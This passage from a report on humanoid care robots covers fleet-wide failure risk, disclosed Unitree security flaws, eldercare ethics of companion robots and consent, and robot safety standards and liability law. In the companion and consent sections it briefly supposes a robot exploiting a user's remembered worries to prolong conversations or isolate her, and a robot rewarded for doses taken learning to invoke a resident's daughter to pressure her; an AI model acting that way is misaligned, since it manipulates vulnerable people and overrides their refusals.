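| Chance that more than five robots fail on a given day | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail on a given day | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

The averages are identical, and on most days the fleet with the common fault looks more reliable. A repair team that can handle five robots a day will almost always keep up with independent faults. With the common fault, there is a 31% chance each year that all 1,000 robots will stop on the same day at least once, and that team would need 200 days to visit them all.

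A nursing home can manage without one robot for a night, and a spare can replace a robot with a worn motor. But a bad software update can disable every robot that installs it, including the spare. If the home has reduced its night staff because robots do the lifting, it may not manage when they all fail, and neighbouring homes with the same model will have none to lend.

Security flaws are worse than random faults in one respect, because an attacker can choose when to exploit them. Past reliability is then a poor guide to the chance of an incident on a given day, which depends on what the attacker wants.

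### Security flaws in Unitree robots

Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1, says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Security researchers reported three groups of problems with its robots that year.

The first report was about Unitree's Go1, a robot dog that had an undocumented means of remote access. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' China committee, calls the flaw intentional. Unitree replied that its newer robot dogs and its humanoids had a more secure design and were unaffected.

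In September, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed another flaw that could let an outsider take control of several Unitree models, including humanoids. PC Gamer reported that the problem could spread from robot to robot on its own. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the researchers had contacted Unitree privately but went public after the company stopped replying in July. Makris said he could not tell whether such flaws were deliberate or due to sloppy development, and considered both equally bad. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users.

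The same month, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported that a Unitree G1 sent sensor and status data to remote servers every five minutes without telling its operator. They call the robot a "covert surveillance node" and say that the transfers violate European data protection law. They also call its security architecture the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, so other companies' robots may have similar flaws.

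The seriousness of the transfers depends on their content. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a 2026 survey, lists joint positions, battery status and recurrent audio among the data reportedly sent. A manufacturer can have good reasons to collect battery readings, but collecting sound from a bedroom is harder to justify. For cloud connections more generally, the survey recommends measuring what a robot sends, where the data goes and whether the user can refuse before calling the connection surveillance. That standard is sensible, and secret transfers fail it whatever they contain, because users can't refuse a transfer they don't know about.

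After those fixes, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two new ways to gain full control of the G1 EDU, the version for research and education, in August 2026. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced them on four robots. He also showed that one robot could compromise another, though he tested this on only two machines in one room. Unitree had closed a related gap in its cloud service in July and had prepared patches for most of the other flaws. But when Laflamme published, no version of the robot's software had been publicly confirmed to include the fixes, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*, so owners could not know which version to install.

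For now, few residents of care homes are at risk. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* cites a report that 74% of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025 went to academic and research bodies and independent developers. It also says that the US Federal Communications Commission added Unitree to its list of national security risks in July 2026. Other manufacturers have similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a flaw in Shark robot vacuums that let strangers control other people's machines. The Jerusalem Post reports that Børnich also accepts that there is always a risk of a security breach.

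### Protections and their costs

Processing data on the robot keeps most pictures inside the building and lets the robot keep working when the internet fails. But the computer draws on the robot's battery, so the robot must either run a smaller model or work a shorter day. NEO's 842 watt-hour battery lasts four hours, so the whole robot uses about 210 watts on average. A computer that drew 100 watts would use nearly half of that. Local processing also doesn't protect privacy during a remote session, because the operator needs the video.

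Masking people in the video helps protect their privacy if the robot does it before the video leaves the building. But the masking has to work on almost every frame, because a single unmasked frame can embarrass someone if an operator saves it. An hour of video of a person at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, so software that missed the person once in 10,000 frames would still send about 11 unmasked.

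Staged updates limit common faults. A company installs new software on a few robots first, watches them, and only then updates the rest. If an update stops a robot within an hour, a trial on ten robots will reveal it the same day and spare the other 990. Rare faults are harder to catch. Suppose that an update causes one failure in 10,000 operating hours:

- Ten robots working 16 hours have a 1.6% chance of revealing it in a day.
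- All 1,000 robots would have about 1.6 such failures a day.
- A 95% chance of revealing it takes about 30,000 hours, or 19 days with 100 robots.

Waiting 19 days is reasonable for an update that teaches the robots a new way to fold towels. But if the update fixes a security hole, the other 900 robots stay exposed during the wait, so the company has to weigh the risk of a bad fix against the risk of an attack. A staged rollout also cannot help with a flaw that every robot has had since it left the factory.

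People near the robot need a way to stop it that does not depend on the network. A stop button in a phone app may fail when the connection does, and an attacker who controls the robot's main software could make the robot ignore it. A button on the robot's body, wired to a separate safety controller, avoids both problems. A resident lying in bed may not be able to reach it, so a care home would need a second button beside the bed and would have to accept that people will sometimes press it by mistake. If someone presses the button while the robot is lifting a person, the robot should lower that person gently. The software for this has to be on the robot, and untested remote updates must not be able to change it.

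## Attachment, deception and consent in eldercare

A nursing-home resident may agree to a robot's cameras and still be wrong about whether the robot is fond of her. Arguments about companion robots often run together four things that can occur separately:

- Deception is deliberately causing someone to believe something false, such as that a robot is pleased to see them.
- Attachment is an emotional bond. People can be attached to a robot, as they can to an old car, without any false belief about it.
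- Dependence is reliance that has got out of hand. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, define it by emotional disruption or reduced control, for example distress when the system is unavailable.
- Consent is agreement by someone who understands the proposal and is free to refuse it or to change their mind.

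### Comfort that rests on a mistake

The best-known objection to companion robots comes from Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, and develops an argument about robot pets from *The march of the robot dogs*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Robots cannot love people or care about them.
2. So anyone who feels cared for by a robot mistakenly believes, perhaps unconsciously, that it cares.
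3. People want to be cared for, not merely to believe that they are.
4. So comfort of this kind does not make their lives go better.
5. It is wrong to deceive people intentionally, even to make them happy.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to use robots for emotional care.

To support premise 3, they borrow the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people a convincing illusion of a better life. They think most people would refuse to swap their real life for it. They see nothing wrong with robot friends if robots could really feel affection, but they think such affection is highly unlikely, partly because robots don't share human frailty and mortality.

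Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, dispute premise 2, arguing that older people may know that a robot is a machine and still enjoy acting as if it were alive, much as people cry at a film without thinking that the actor has died. Sparrow and Sparrow had already allowed that an undeceived person might enjoy a robot, but they compare it to having an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but no substitute for company and unlikely to bring lasting benefit.

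*A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes five women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, who lived with a small talking robot for 18 months. Four wanted to keep it, so their interest had not worn off, but psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. The sample is very small, and the women's enjoyment doesn't show what they believed about the robot.

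Nozick's machine is also a poor comparison for most companion robots, because the machine replaces a person's whole life, while a robotic seal takes up a few minutes of the day. Premise 3 is most convincing when the robot takes the place of people.

### Fewer visits from people

Sparrow and Sparrow's other main argument concerns that replacement, and it applies to cleaning and lifting robots as well as companions:

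1. Older people's health and happiness depend partly on contact with other people.
2. Many get most of their contact from staff who wash them, feed them or clean their rooms.
3. Care providers under financial pressure will use robots to employ fewer staff.
4. So robots will reduce human contact and leave older people worse off.

Some evidence supports premise 1. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago, in which lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. However, early Alzheimer's may also cause people to withdraw from others.

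The argument depends most on premise 3. Sparrow and Sparrow point out that staff made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so a manager who wants to save money has few other costs to cut. The Japanese survey of nursing homes found more employees in homes with robots, but it did not record hours or conversation. The argument therefore describes a serious risk rather than an inevitable result. Sparrow and Sparrow accept robots that help staff with lifting, provided homes do not then cut staff or hours of care.

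Sharkey and Sharkey also worry about reduced human contact, and they raise five other concerns. Robots used insensitively could make people feel like objects and take away their sense of control. They could invade privacy. They could restrict liberty, from mild steps like turning off a forgotten cooker to keeping someone indoors. Companion robots could deceive people and treat them like children. When an older person controls the robot, it is unclear how far it should obey them if they are confused, or who is responsible if it does.

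These concerns can conflict. A robot that always obeys leaves its user in control, but Sharkey and Sharkey ask what it should do if the user asks to be thrown off the balcony. A robot that overrules its user for safety protects them from such harm but takes away some of their liberty.

### Help without a helper

Human care can take away control too. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a woman who told a British parliamentary committee about visiting her husband in hospital. He had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half and was almost in tears. When she complained, a nurse told her not to worry because they would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that took him to the toilet when he asked would have spared him this. Some people may also prefer a machine to a stranger for help with using the toilet or bathing.

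Sparrow notes in a later paper that people widely recognise a human carer's failure to show respect as a moral failing. That is true, and a good reason to demand better care, but recognising the failing would not have brought the bottle any sooner.

A stroke in 2002 left Henry Evans unable to speak or move his limbs, and he and Jane Evans went on to pioneer assistive robots for disabled people. He says that for people as severely disabled as he is, "robots are the best hope for significant independence". Miller and colleagues quote him in support of AIREC, and argue that someone who needs a carer for every move can go only where and when a carer is free to take them.

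Sparrow and Sparrow reply that a robot can satisfy people's wishes without giving them the recognition that comes when another person takes those wishes seriously. This objection may matter when a resident and a cleaner discuss where to put her photographs. It is less convincing for scratching an itch or going to the toilet, where most people are glad not to need anyone's recognition. Evans's statement is one man's view, and it supports robots that their users direct, but it doesn't support giving a talking companion to someone who has not asked for one.

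Defenders of robots also say that the fair comparison is often with no help at all. Sparrow and Sparrow say this misrepresents the choice, because society could pay for more carers, and an older person might prefer a short visit from a human to a long one from a robot. The defenders' comparison is right for a resident who needs help at three in the morning when the only night nurse is busy, but not for the government that sets the home's budget, which could fund more staff.

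The same problem affects research. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that a prisoner in solitary confinement might benefit from a robot companion but would benefit far more from friendly company. A trial that compares a robotic dog with no activity may mostly measure how dull it is to have nothing to do. The robot would be less likely to outperform a person who sits and holds the resident's hand.

Sparrow and Sparrow propose settling the matter with a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would question roboticists and critics at length and then vote. They expect such a group to reject most of the proposed uses, though they acknowledge a study in which older participants were enthusiastic about the robot they tried.

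### A resident who thinks the seal is a pet

Suppose a woman with dementia strokes a robotic seal and asks a care worker whether it has eaten. The care worker has not deceived her yet, because the woman formed the false belief herself, though the seal's designers made it look and sound alive.

The Ethics Centre's *Can robots solve our aged care crisis* reports the view that such a belief should not matter if it brings comfort. This is reasonable for a single happy afternoon, particularly if a correction would upset her and she would soon forget it, but it should not be used to justify telling her anything at all. The care worker can ask about the pets she used to have, or say that the seal seems to like being stroked, without inventing a feeding schedule. If she begins saving her own lunch for the seal, or panics when its battery runs out, the belief is harming her and staff need to step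 in.

Delusion and attachment also need different responses. The review *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* reports that some people with dementia formed strong bonds with robotic pets. Telling such a person that the pet is a robot might correct a false belief but leave the bond intact, so staff would still have to be careful about taking the pet away.

A machine that nobody would mistake for an animal can mislead people more seriously than a toy seal mistaken for a live one. Sharkey and Sharkey praise a smart home built for a man with dementia. If he went to the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter's voice encouraging him to go back to bed, and if he left anyway, it called staff. This respected his freedom better than a locked door would, but he might well have believed that his daughter was in the flat.

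### When the maker closes

Moxie was a 15-inch (38 cm) talking robot for children aged five to ten. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* explained that its lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute and that Moxie would probably stop working within days. The robots had cost $799, and Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that there would be no refunds. Parents had to explain the loss of a companion to their children.

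The robots' hardware was still sound, but according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*, Moxie needed a constant connection to a language model that Embodied paid for. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* describes the company's late remedy, a program called OpenMoxie that would run basic functions on a computer in the owner's home. Owners first had to install an urgent update. The *OpenMoxie Release* notice offers no customer support and refers people with questions to an online forum. Many parents could manage this setup, but an 88-year-old who lives alone probably could not.

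A child who knew that Moxie was a machine could still be hurt by losing it, and so could an older person. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies of companion AI in general, found that users described distress and grief when companies shut a companion down, and also when they changed how it behaved through updates or new content filters. Some users tried to rebuild the earlier version elsewhere from saved conversations.

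Residents can also lose a robot when a research project ends. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026), a study of video-calling robots in Canadian care homes and a delivery robot in the United States, includes withdrawal among the ethical tensions it identifies. Before introducing a companion robot, a care home can ask what will still work without the maker's servers and how much notice it will get of any withdrawal. It can also tell residents from the start that the robot may be taken away, and have a familiar member of staff present when it is.

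### Companions that talk and remember

A robot with a language model can deceive people more directly than Paro can, because it can make false statements such as "I missed you" as well as appear affectionate. Developers can train it not to say such things and to answer honestly when someone asks if it is alive, so language models could also make robots less deceptive. However, a company that charges a monthly fee for a companion robot profits when customers find it hard to stop using it. A robot that remembers a user's worries and regrets could use them to prolong conversations or to discourage the user from joining other people for lunch.

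The newest evidence on older users mostly concerns software. In spring 2026, Chen and colleagues surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, of whom 168 used conversational AI for companionship. Adjusted for health, household and other circumstances, these users' scores on a three-question loneliness scale were 1.2 points lower than non-users'. The difference was 1.6 points for people with relatively few human contacts and 0.7 for those with relatively many. But among users, loneliness scores were about 0.75 points higher for each additional point of emotional dependence.

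This fits the idea that AI companions help isolated people most and that dependence is the main concern. But the survey questioned people only once, so it cannot establish cause and effect. People may become dependent because they are lonely, and those who found the software unhelpful may have stopped using it before the survey.

Studies that follow people over time are less encouraging, though they do not focus on older people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the chatbot service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and links sustained use for companionship to less human interaction and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, so the result depends partly on a statistical correction for those who dropped out. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that some dependence scales may mix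 emotional with practical reliance. An older woman who relies on a robot to remember her appointments could therefore be wrongly classed as emotionally dependent on it.

Studies of talking robots are small. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes one in which 30 older people who lived alone had an AI care robot for two months and 30 did not. Changes in loneliness and depression differed significantly between the two groups, and users spoke of companionship and restored routines. In another study, 25 people in London and Osaka saw potential in a robot with a language model, but worried about shallow conversation, privacy and losing human contact. UC Davis's year-long study of the humanoid robot Abi may show whether users become dependent over months, as sceptics fear.

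These studies are about loneliness and acceptance, and give little idea of how often a companion tells an older person something false or dangerous. For example, if a woman with memory loss asks whether she has taken her tablets and the robot wrongly says no, she may take them twice. The people who most need the reminder are the least able to check it. The robot should answer such questions from the medication record or call a nurse, rather than rely on its memory of a conversation.

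### Consent in the morning and in the evening

People with dementia lose the ability to consent gradually. Someone may be able to choose a companion robot but not understand what happens to its recordings, and may be clear-headed in the morning but confused by evening. Good practice is therefore to assess capacity for each decision when it arises, by checking whether the person can understand the relevant facts, remember them long enough to weigh them, and communicate a choice.

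For lasting decisions, such as whether to have a robot in the room at all, staff can ask the resident at a time when they are thinking clearly and record the answer. If the resident cannot decide even then, a relative or legal representative may give proxy consent, guided by what the resident would have wanted. But proxies have their own interests. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a family reassuring itself that Granny has the robot to talk to, and ask whether children should be allowed to sign away a parent's privacy. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, some only children did not object to a parent becoming attached to a robot, particularly one who lived alone. Their view is understandable, but it is not evidence of what the parent wants.

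Proxy consent permits staff to offer the robot, but they still need the resident's assent, meaning willingness at that moment, each time they use it. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest requiring robots to ask permission before they touch or move anyone. A confused person's "yes" is weaker than consent, but a "no", a stiffened arm or a turned head is a good reason to stop anything optional. Robots will sometimes miss these signs. If a robot asked a resident ten times a day and mistook a refusal for agreement once in every 200 requests, it would act against her wishes about 18 times a year.

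Refusal is harder to handle when the task is important. Suppose staff send a robot with a blood-pressure tablet and the resident won't take it. The robot should take the tablet away and tell a nurse. If the resident has the capacity to decide, she may refuse even if the refusal is unwise. If she lacks that capacity, the nurse can find out whether the tablet makes her dizzy or is hard to swallow, and try again later. Any decision to give it against her wishes belongs to clinicians and the people who represent her. A robot that repeated the request every five minutes would wear her down, and a robot whose developers rewarded it for doses taken might learn to mention her daughter to get her to comply.

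The right to refuse a robot also depends on being able to send it away. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, 41 people received a Hyodol doll at home and six returned it within a week. In the Canadian care homes that Hung and colleagues studied, relatives could start a video call and drive the robot themselves, without the resident having to do anything. This helps residents who can't work a telephone, but it also takes away their chance to decline the call. Residents who share a lounge with a patrolling humanoid cannot send it back, and they can avoid it only if the home keeps another room where it does not go.

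## Standards, law and liability

A resident who shares a lounge with a patrolling humanoid robot has to trust that someone has checked whether it could fall on her. Who must check, and how thoroughly, depends on the country, the type of building and what the maker says the robot is for.

### From a voluntary standard to a law

A standard is a technical document in which experts agree on how to make or test something. Standards are voluntary, so a company that ignores one breaks no law, but it may lose sales. Carole Franklin runs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, she says that companies have to comply once customers or regulators ask for certification.

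A law is binding but usually sets a general goal, for example that a machine must be stable enough to use safely. Engineers still have to decide how steep a slope or how hard a push it should withstand.

The European Union links standards to law through a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission can list the European version of a standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. If a maker follows it, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A maker may use another method but must then show that it is good enough. The Commission changes the list by formal decision, as in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) on machinery. An ISO standard that is not on the list gives no presumption, even if it is technically excellent.

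### Which standard covers which robot

| Standard | Status | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Industrial robots and their installation | Hazards of moving around, healthcare, lifting people |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Current edition in June 2026 | Personal care robots, including those that carry people | Industrial settings |
| ISO 13482, revised | Final draft in June 2026 | Service robots at home and at work | Industrial robots, medical devices, transporting people |
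| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026, expected around May 2028 | Industrial robots that must balance | Non-industrial settings |

Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for companies that make industrial robots, and part 2 is for integrators, the firms that install them in a workplace. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the standard's revision took nearly eight years and added cybersecurity requirements. The revised standard is of little use for a walking robot like Digit because it does not cover the hazards of walking. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard for driverless trucks also excludes balancing robots, and that ISO 13482 does not apply in industry.

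ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO approved the project in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft, the first of three main stages. At each of the next two, at least 75% of the member bodies that vote must approve it (ISO, 2026). On that schedule, the standard would be published in May 2028, about a year after the first customers are due to get Digit 5. ISO also plans a second part, on installing these robots, but there is no draft yet.

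ISO defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public is excluded or restricted. The draft therefore covers a two-legged robot that carries totes in a closed warehouse, but not the same robot carrying laundry in a care home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel only an operator controls, so it would not cover a humanoid steered by a remote pilot, even in a warehouse.

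For homes and other non-industrial settings, ISO refers makers to ISO 13482. The current edition, ISO (2014), covers "mobile servant", "physical assistant" and "person carrier" robots. The draft revision, ISO (2024), drops person carriers and sets no requirements for transporting people. It addresses cybersecurity, autonomous decisions and robots that become unstable while travelling, carrying a load or colliding with something. In a footnote, ISO tells designers to consider whether the data in certain other standards, including one on how fast people approach machines, suit elderly people and children. By June 2026 the revision was a final draft awaiting formal approval.

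A robot that folds laundry in a care home would have a suitable standard, though not one written for humanoids, but a robot that lifts residents would have none. According to DPS's *ISO/WD 25874*, even the planned standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots excludes transporting or lifting people. The maker of a successor to AIREC would have to build its safety case from its own risk assessment and standards for hoists and medical equipment.

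The committees have limited research to draw on. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or ethics.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions explains that a correction changed the date from 14 January, which some guides still give. Under the regulation, software can count as a safety component. A company that builds machines only for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the rules cover Amazon's Vulcan robot in Hamburg even if Amazon never sells it.

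Makers can assess most machines themselves before attaching the CE mark, but six categories need an independent assessment. Two of these concern machine learning. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The other category is machines with such systems built in, which need the assessment "in respect only of those systems" (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

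A policy that keeps learning to fold towels does not put a robot in either category, because folding is not a safety function, but a learned model that detects people and stops the robot may. Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, so it may fall into one of these categories if Agility Robotics sells it in Europe.

Lawyers and engineers can reasonably disagree about whether a model that learned during development but no longer changes is "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it is, because its behaviour emerged from training and remains hard to predict. The term more naturally describes a system that changes during use. But the practical reason for an outside check is that nobody can read the model's rules and verify them, and this is equally true of both kinds of model. A maker of a learned person detector would therefore be wise to get an outside check whichever definition applies.

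### What remains of the AI Act for robots

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied its duties for "high-risk" systems directly to some machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving machinery from Section A of the act's Annex I to Section B, where almost none of the act applies directly. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

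The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. They will cover risk management, training data, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* misleadingly lists machinery in a table of products that come under the AI Act in August 2028, though the text below it explains the move correctly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

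Not every robot with AI will face these requirements. Two conditions must both hold:

1. The AI is a safety component of the product, or is itself the product.
2. The product needs an independent safety assessment.

AI that serves only automation or convenience does not normally count as a safety component. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, however, it can still count if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a learned policy that controls a robot lifting a person could qualify. But the high-risk rules apply only if the machine also needs independent assessment, which it may not if its safety functions are all conventional. The policy controlling the robot that holds a resident could then fall outside those rules because a simpler controller supervises it.

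### When a lifting robot is a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether a care robot counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends, as shown by its instructions and advertising. Medical purposes include treating disease and compensating for an injury or disability. A robot sold to move people who cannot stand because of a disability would probably qualify, while one sold to carry laundry would not, even if a carer misused it to lift someone. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration also regulates powered patient lifts as medical devices.

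Medical devices stay in Section A of the AI Act's annex, so from 2 August 2028 its high-risk duties can apply to them directly, though the European Commission can limit duties that other product law already covers. The high-risk duties again apply only to devices that require an independent assessment. Ordinary patient hoists are normally in the lowest risk class, which makers assess themselves. If regulators put a lifting robot in the same class, it would also be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties. Regulators would have good reason to choose a higher class for a machine that autonomously selects how to hold a frail person.

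### The United States, Japan and China

The US has no federal safety rule written specifically for humanoids. The Occupational Safety and Health Act, which the agency OSHA enforces, gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a breach, OSHA has to show that:

- the hazard existed;
- the employer or its industry recognised it;
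- it was likely to cause death or serious harm;
- the employer had a feasible way to reduce it.

A voluntary standard can help show that an industry knows about a hazard. The work on ISO 25785-1 is good evidence that the industry knows humanoids can fall on people, so an employer could not easily claim ignorance of that risk, even before the standard is published.

American buyers can also ask for field certification. An inspector from a testing laboratory examines a machine where it will work, mostly for electrical and fire hazards, and attaches a label if it passes. The label is useful when no suitable product standard exists, but it applies to that machine as the inspector found it and is little evidence of how a learned policy will behave later.

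In Japan, the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires employers to fence off industrial robots or take similar precautions if contact could endanger workers. It exempts robots with motors rated at 80 watts or less. Since 2013 the labour ministry has also accepted robots without fences if a risk assessment shows they are safe or if they meet ISO's requirements. These rules protect workers but not care-home residents. Japan's Product Liability Act covers manufactured goods, so it applies to a robot with faulty software but not to software supplied on its own.

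China's industry ministry has proposed setting at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the draft was open for comment until 23 September 2026 and covers capability grades, safety, ethics and a unique identifier for each robot. The number means little until the ministry decides which standards will be mandatory, since Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones. The identifiers could be more useful, because they would help a maker find every robot affected by a faulty update. China's Civil Code already makes producers liable for defective products and requires them to act if they discover a defect after sale, for example by warning users or recalling the product.

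### One faulty update, two injuries

Suppose that in 2029 a European maker sends an update to a wheeled robot used in both warehouses and care homes. The update's new person-detection model, made by another company, often misses people who are bending down. In a warehouse, the robot's arm hits a worker picking up a label, breaking his wrist. In a care home, the same movement knocks over an 85-year-old woman reaching for her slipper, and she breaks her hip.

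| | Warehouse worker | Care-home resident |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Liable for the defective update | Same, but the needs of frail users count |
| Model supplier | Liable if its model was defective | Same |
| Integrator | Answers for how it installed the robot | Same |
| Operator | Owes him an employer's duties | Owes her proper care |
| Insurer | Work-injury insurance usually pays first | A liability insurer pays if its client is liable |

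The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the previous rules. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even without proof of negligence, and it treats software as a product. A manufacturer often has a defence if the product did not have the defect when sold, but not if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control.

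The injured person still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Few residents could analyse a neural network, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence. A court can also presume a defect if there was an obvious malfunction, or if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Whether a product is defective depends partly on the needs of its intended users. A robot's failure to see someone bending down would be a defect in a warehouse or a care home. But if the robot sees the person and only brushes against them, contact that would be acceptable with a healthy worker might be a defect in a robot sold for use around frail residents.

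The model supplier can be liable as the maker of a component. Its best defence would be that the model was sound and the robot maker caused the fault, for example by connecting the model to a camera with too narrow a view. Each company can be liable for the whole loss, and their contract may decide how they share it. Mondaq sensibly advises companies to settle in advance who is accountable for such injuries, but a contract between them cannot take away the victim's rights under the directive.

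The integrator legally becomes a manufacturer if it makes a "substantial modification". The European Union defines this as a change that the original maker did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protection that alters the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Fitting a heavier arm that needs a counterweight would probably qualify. In this case the integrator changed nothing, so it is unlikely to be liable unless it set the arm to move too fast for the site.

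The operators' duties differ most. The warehouse must assess the risks to its staff, train them and respond to reports of danger. The care home owes its staff the same duties, but it also owes the resident safe care. She cannot be expected to learn how a robot behaves or wear a high-visibility vest. If staff in either place had reported near misses since the update and the manager had kept the robots running, the operator would be in a much weaker legal position.

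In the US, OSHA could penalise the warehouse, but the general duty it enforces protects employees, so the resident would have to rely on other law. Federal rules require nursing homes that take public funding to keep residents' surroundings as free of accident hazards as possible, and the resident could also sue the home for negligence. The worker would normally receive workers' compensation without proving fault. In return, he generally could not sue his employer, though he could sue the robot's maker. The compensation insurer could also try to recover its costs from the maker. The resident would have no automatic payment and might wait years for a settlement.

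Insurers have little experience with these risks. Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance, a Japanese insurer, is selling policies for users of D1, a wheeled humanoid, and names injury, property damage and data leaks from cyberattacks as risks. It also bought shares in a developer of AI for robots in July 2026, and Infobae infers that it is still learning how often such machines fail. An invented example shows why that is hard. Suppose that each robot works 5,000 hours a year and an average claim costs $100,000:

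- At one claim per 100,000 hours, the expected cost is $5,000 per robot each year.
- At one claim per 20,000 hours, it is $25,000.

In 65,000 hours, roughly Digit's reported total, the insurer would expect 0.65 claims at the lower rate and 3.25 at the higher one. Even at the higher rate, the insurer would have a 16% chance of seeing at most one claim, so a dangerous robot could look cheap to insure. One faulty update could also cause several claims at once.

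### Robots that keep learning

A certificate describes a robot as it was when an assessor examined it. If the robot's software changes every few months, regulators and makers have three main ways to keep the certificate meaningful.

One option is to recertify the robot after each change. This gives the clearest evidence but delays updates. If a maker releases a model every six months and assessment takes three months, the robots will always run a model that is between three and nine months old. Urgent safety fixes would also have to wait for assessment, and assessors cannot repeat millions of hours of testing for every version.

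Makers can freeze a robot's model after certification. This keeps its behaviour consistent, which is valuable in a care home, but also preserves its mistakes. A frozen model may not recognise a new kind of walking frame. The law can also encourage freezing. According to Cooley, the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to AI systems put on the market before those duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A maker might therefore put off a worthwhile safety improvement to keep the exemption. A care home that uses a cloud model would also need the supplier to promise in the contract not to replace it without notice.

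The third option is to certify only the separate safety layer and let the task policy change. The Machinery Regulation is close to this approach, since it requires independent assessment only of learned systems that perform safety functions. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced certification of a fast, fenceless industrial arm whose safety functions detect people and adjust its speed. This is the manufacturer's own announcement, but the approach makes sense for a fixed arm, which can safely stop before it reaches anyone.

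That argument fails when the robot's job is to hold someone, because stopping may not be safe and the safety layer may not detect a painful hold. When the robot lifts someone, the learned policy helps keep that person safe, so assessors need to examine it too.

A compromise is to approve a range of changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration allows this for medical devices with AI. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes and how it will test them, and if the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A warehouse robot's plan could permit new grasps for boxes below a certain weight. A lifting robot's plan could permit better speech recognition but require a new assessment for any change to how it holds a person.

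Cybersecurity certification does not replace such a plan. SGS, a testing company, checked the security of software updates when it assessed a Dobot robot arm against ISO 10218-1:2025. Such checks help ensure that an update comes from the right company and that nobody has altered it. The faulty detector in the example would have passed, because its maker sent it deliberately.

The EU's definition of a substantial modification would not cover that update either, because it includes only changes the maker did not foresee or plan. The maker must still ensure that the updated robot meets the safety requirements, and if an independent body approved the detector, the maker must tell that body about changes that could affect the approval. If the maker did its own assessment, however, outsiders might not examine the new model until after the robot has hurt someone.
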